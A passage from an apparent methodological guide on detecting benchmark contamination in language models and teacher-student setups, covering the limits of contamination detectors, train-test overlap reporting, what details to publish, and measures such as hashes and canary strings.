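LLM Dataset Inference did worse on real benchmarks. It wrongly indicated that three OLMo 2 models had trained on the training parts of MMLU and DROP, a reading test. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test parts of these benchmarks differ in style or difficulty, and that this difference caused the false positives. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference improved from 12 to 23 correct answers out of 32 when it had much more text to learn from, but few benchmarks are large enough to provide that much text.

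Detectors can also miss real contamination. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that most detectors performed close to chance on contaminated reasoning models. A clean result is therefore poor evidence that a teacher has not seen a benchmark. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that records of what went into the training data are more reliable. Without such records, the team is better off using articles newer than the teacher. None of the text searches would catch hidden transfer from a related teacher either, because it leaves no matching text.

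### What to publish

Outsiders can repeat these checks only if developers publish enough detail, and many have not. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, looked at 30 language models and found information about overlap for nine. Developers had released the training data for four of these and published their method and results for the other five. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues argue that anyone who reports a score on a public test should do one or the other.

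For a teacher and a student, a useful report would include:

- the manifest, the split unit and the rule for grouping related documents
- everything the team compared with the held-out set, including prompt examples and generated texts
- the code that standardises the text, the length of the word sequences and every threshold
- the number of pairs flagged, confirmed and rejected, and the share of planted copies that the check missed
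- the items removed, the side they came from, and the mix of sources and labels before and after
- the score before and after the removal
- the exact version and release date of the teacher, and the date when each public benchmark appeared

Some projects already publish much of this. *Wieszcz-XIX* comes with complete identifier lists for both sides of its split and lists of everything excluded. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models from Nvidia, names the embedding model and the judge, Claude Opus 4.6. It also gives the similarity scores at which a pair goes to the judge and the severity at which the developers remove an item. Shan Yang released the verdict on each pair along with the thresholds, so readers can change a decision they disagree with and recount. For behavioural detectors, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends also reporting the data used to calibrate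 the detector and an analysis of its false alarms.

If the articles are private or under copyright, the team can publish hashes of the standardised passages. Others can then search their own data for exact copies without receiving the text. Hashes of every five-word sequence would also let them calculate containment, but someone could guess common sequences and reconstruct parts of the articles.

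Publishing the gold labels helps others find mistakes in them, but it also lets the next teacher train on them. The team can add a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that marks the file as test data, so that model developers can filter the file out. Chen and colleagues note that this works only if developers look for the string and choose to remove the file. Encrypting the file keeps the labels out of ordinary web crawls until someone posts a decrypted copy.
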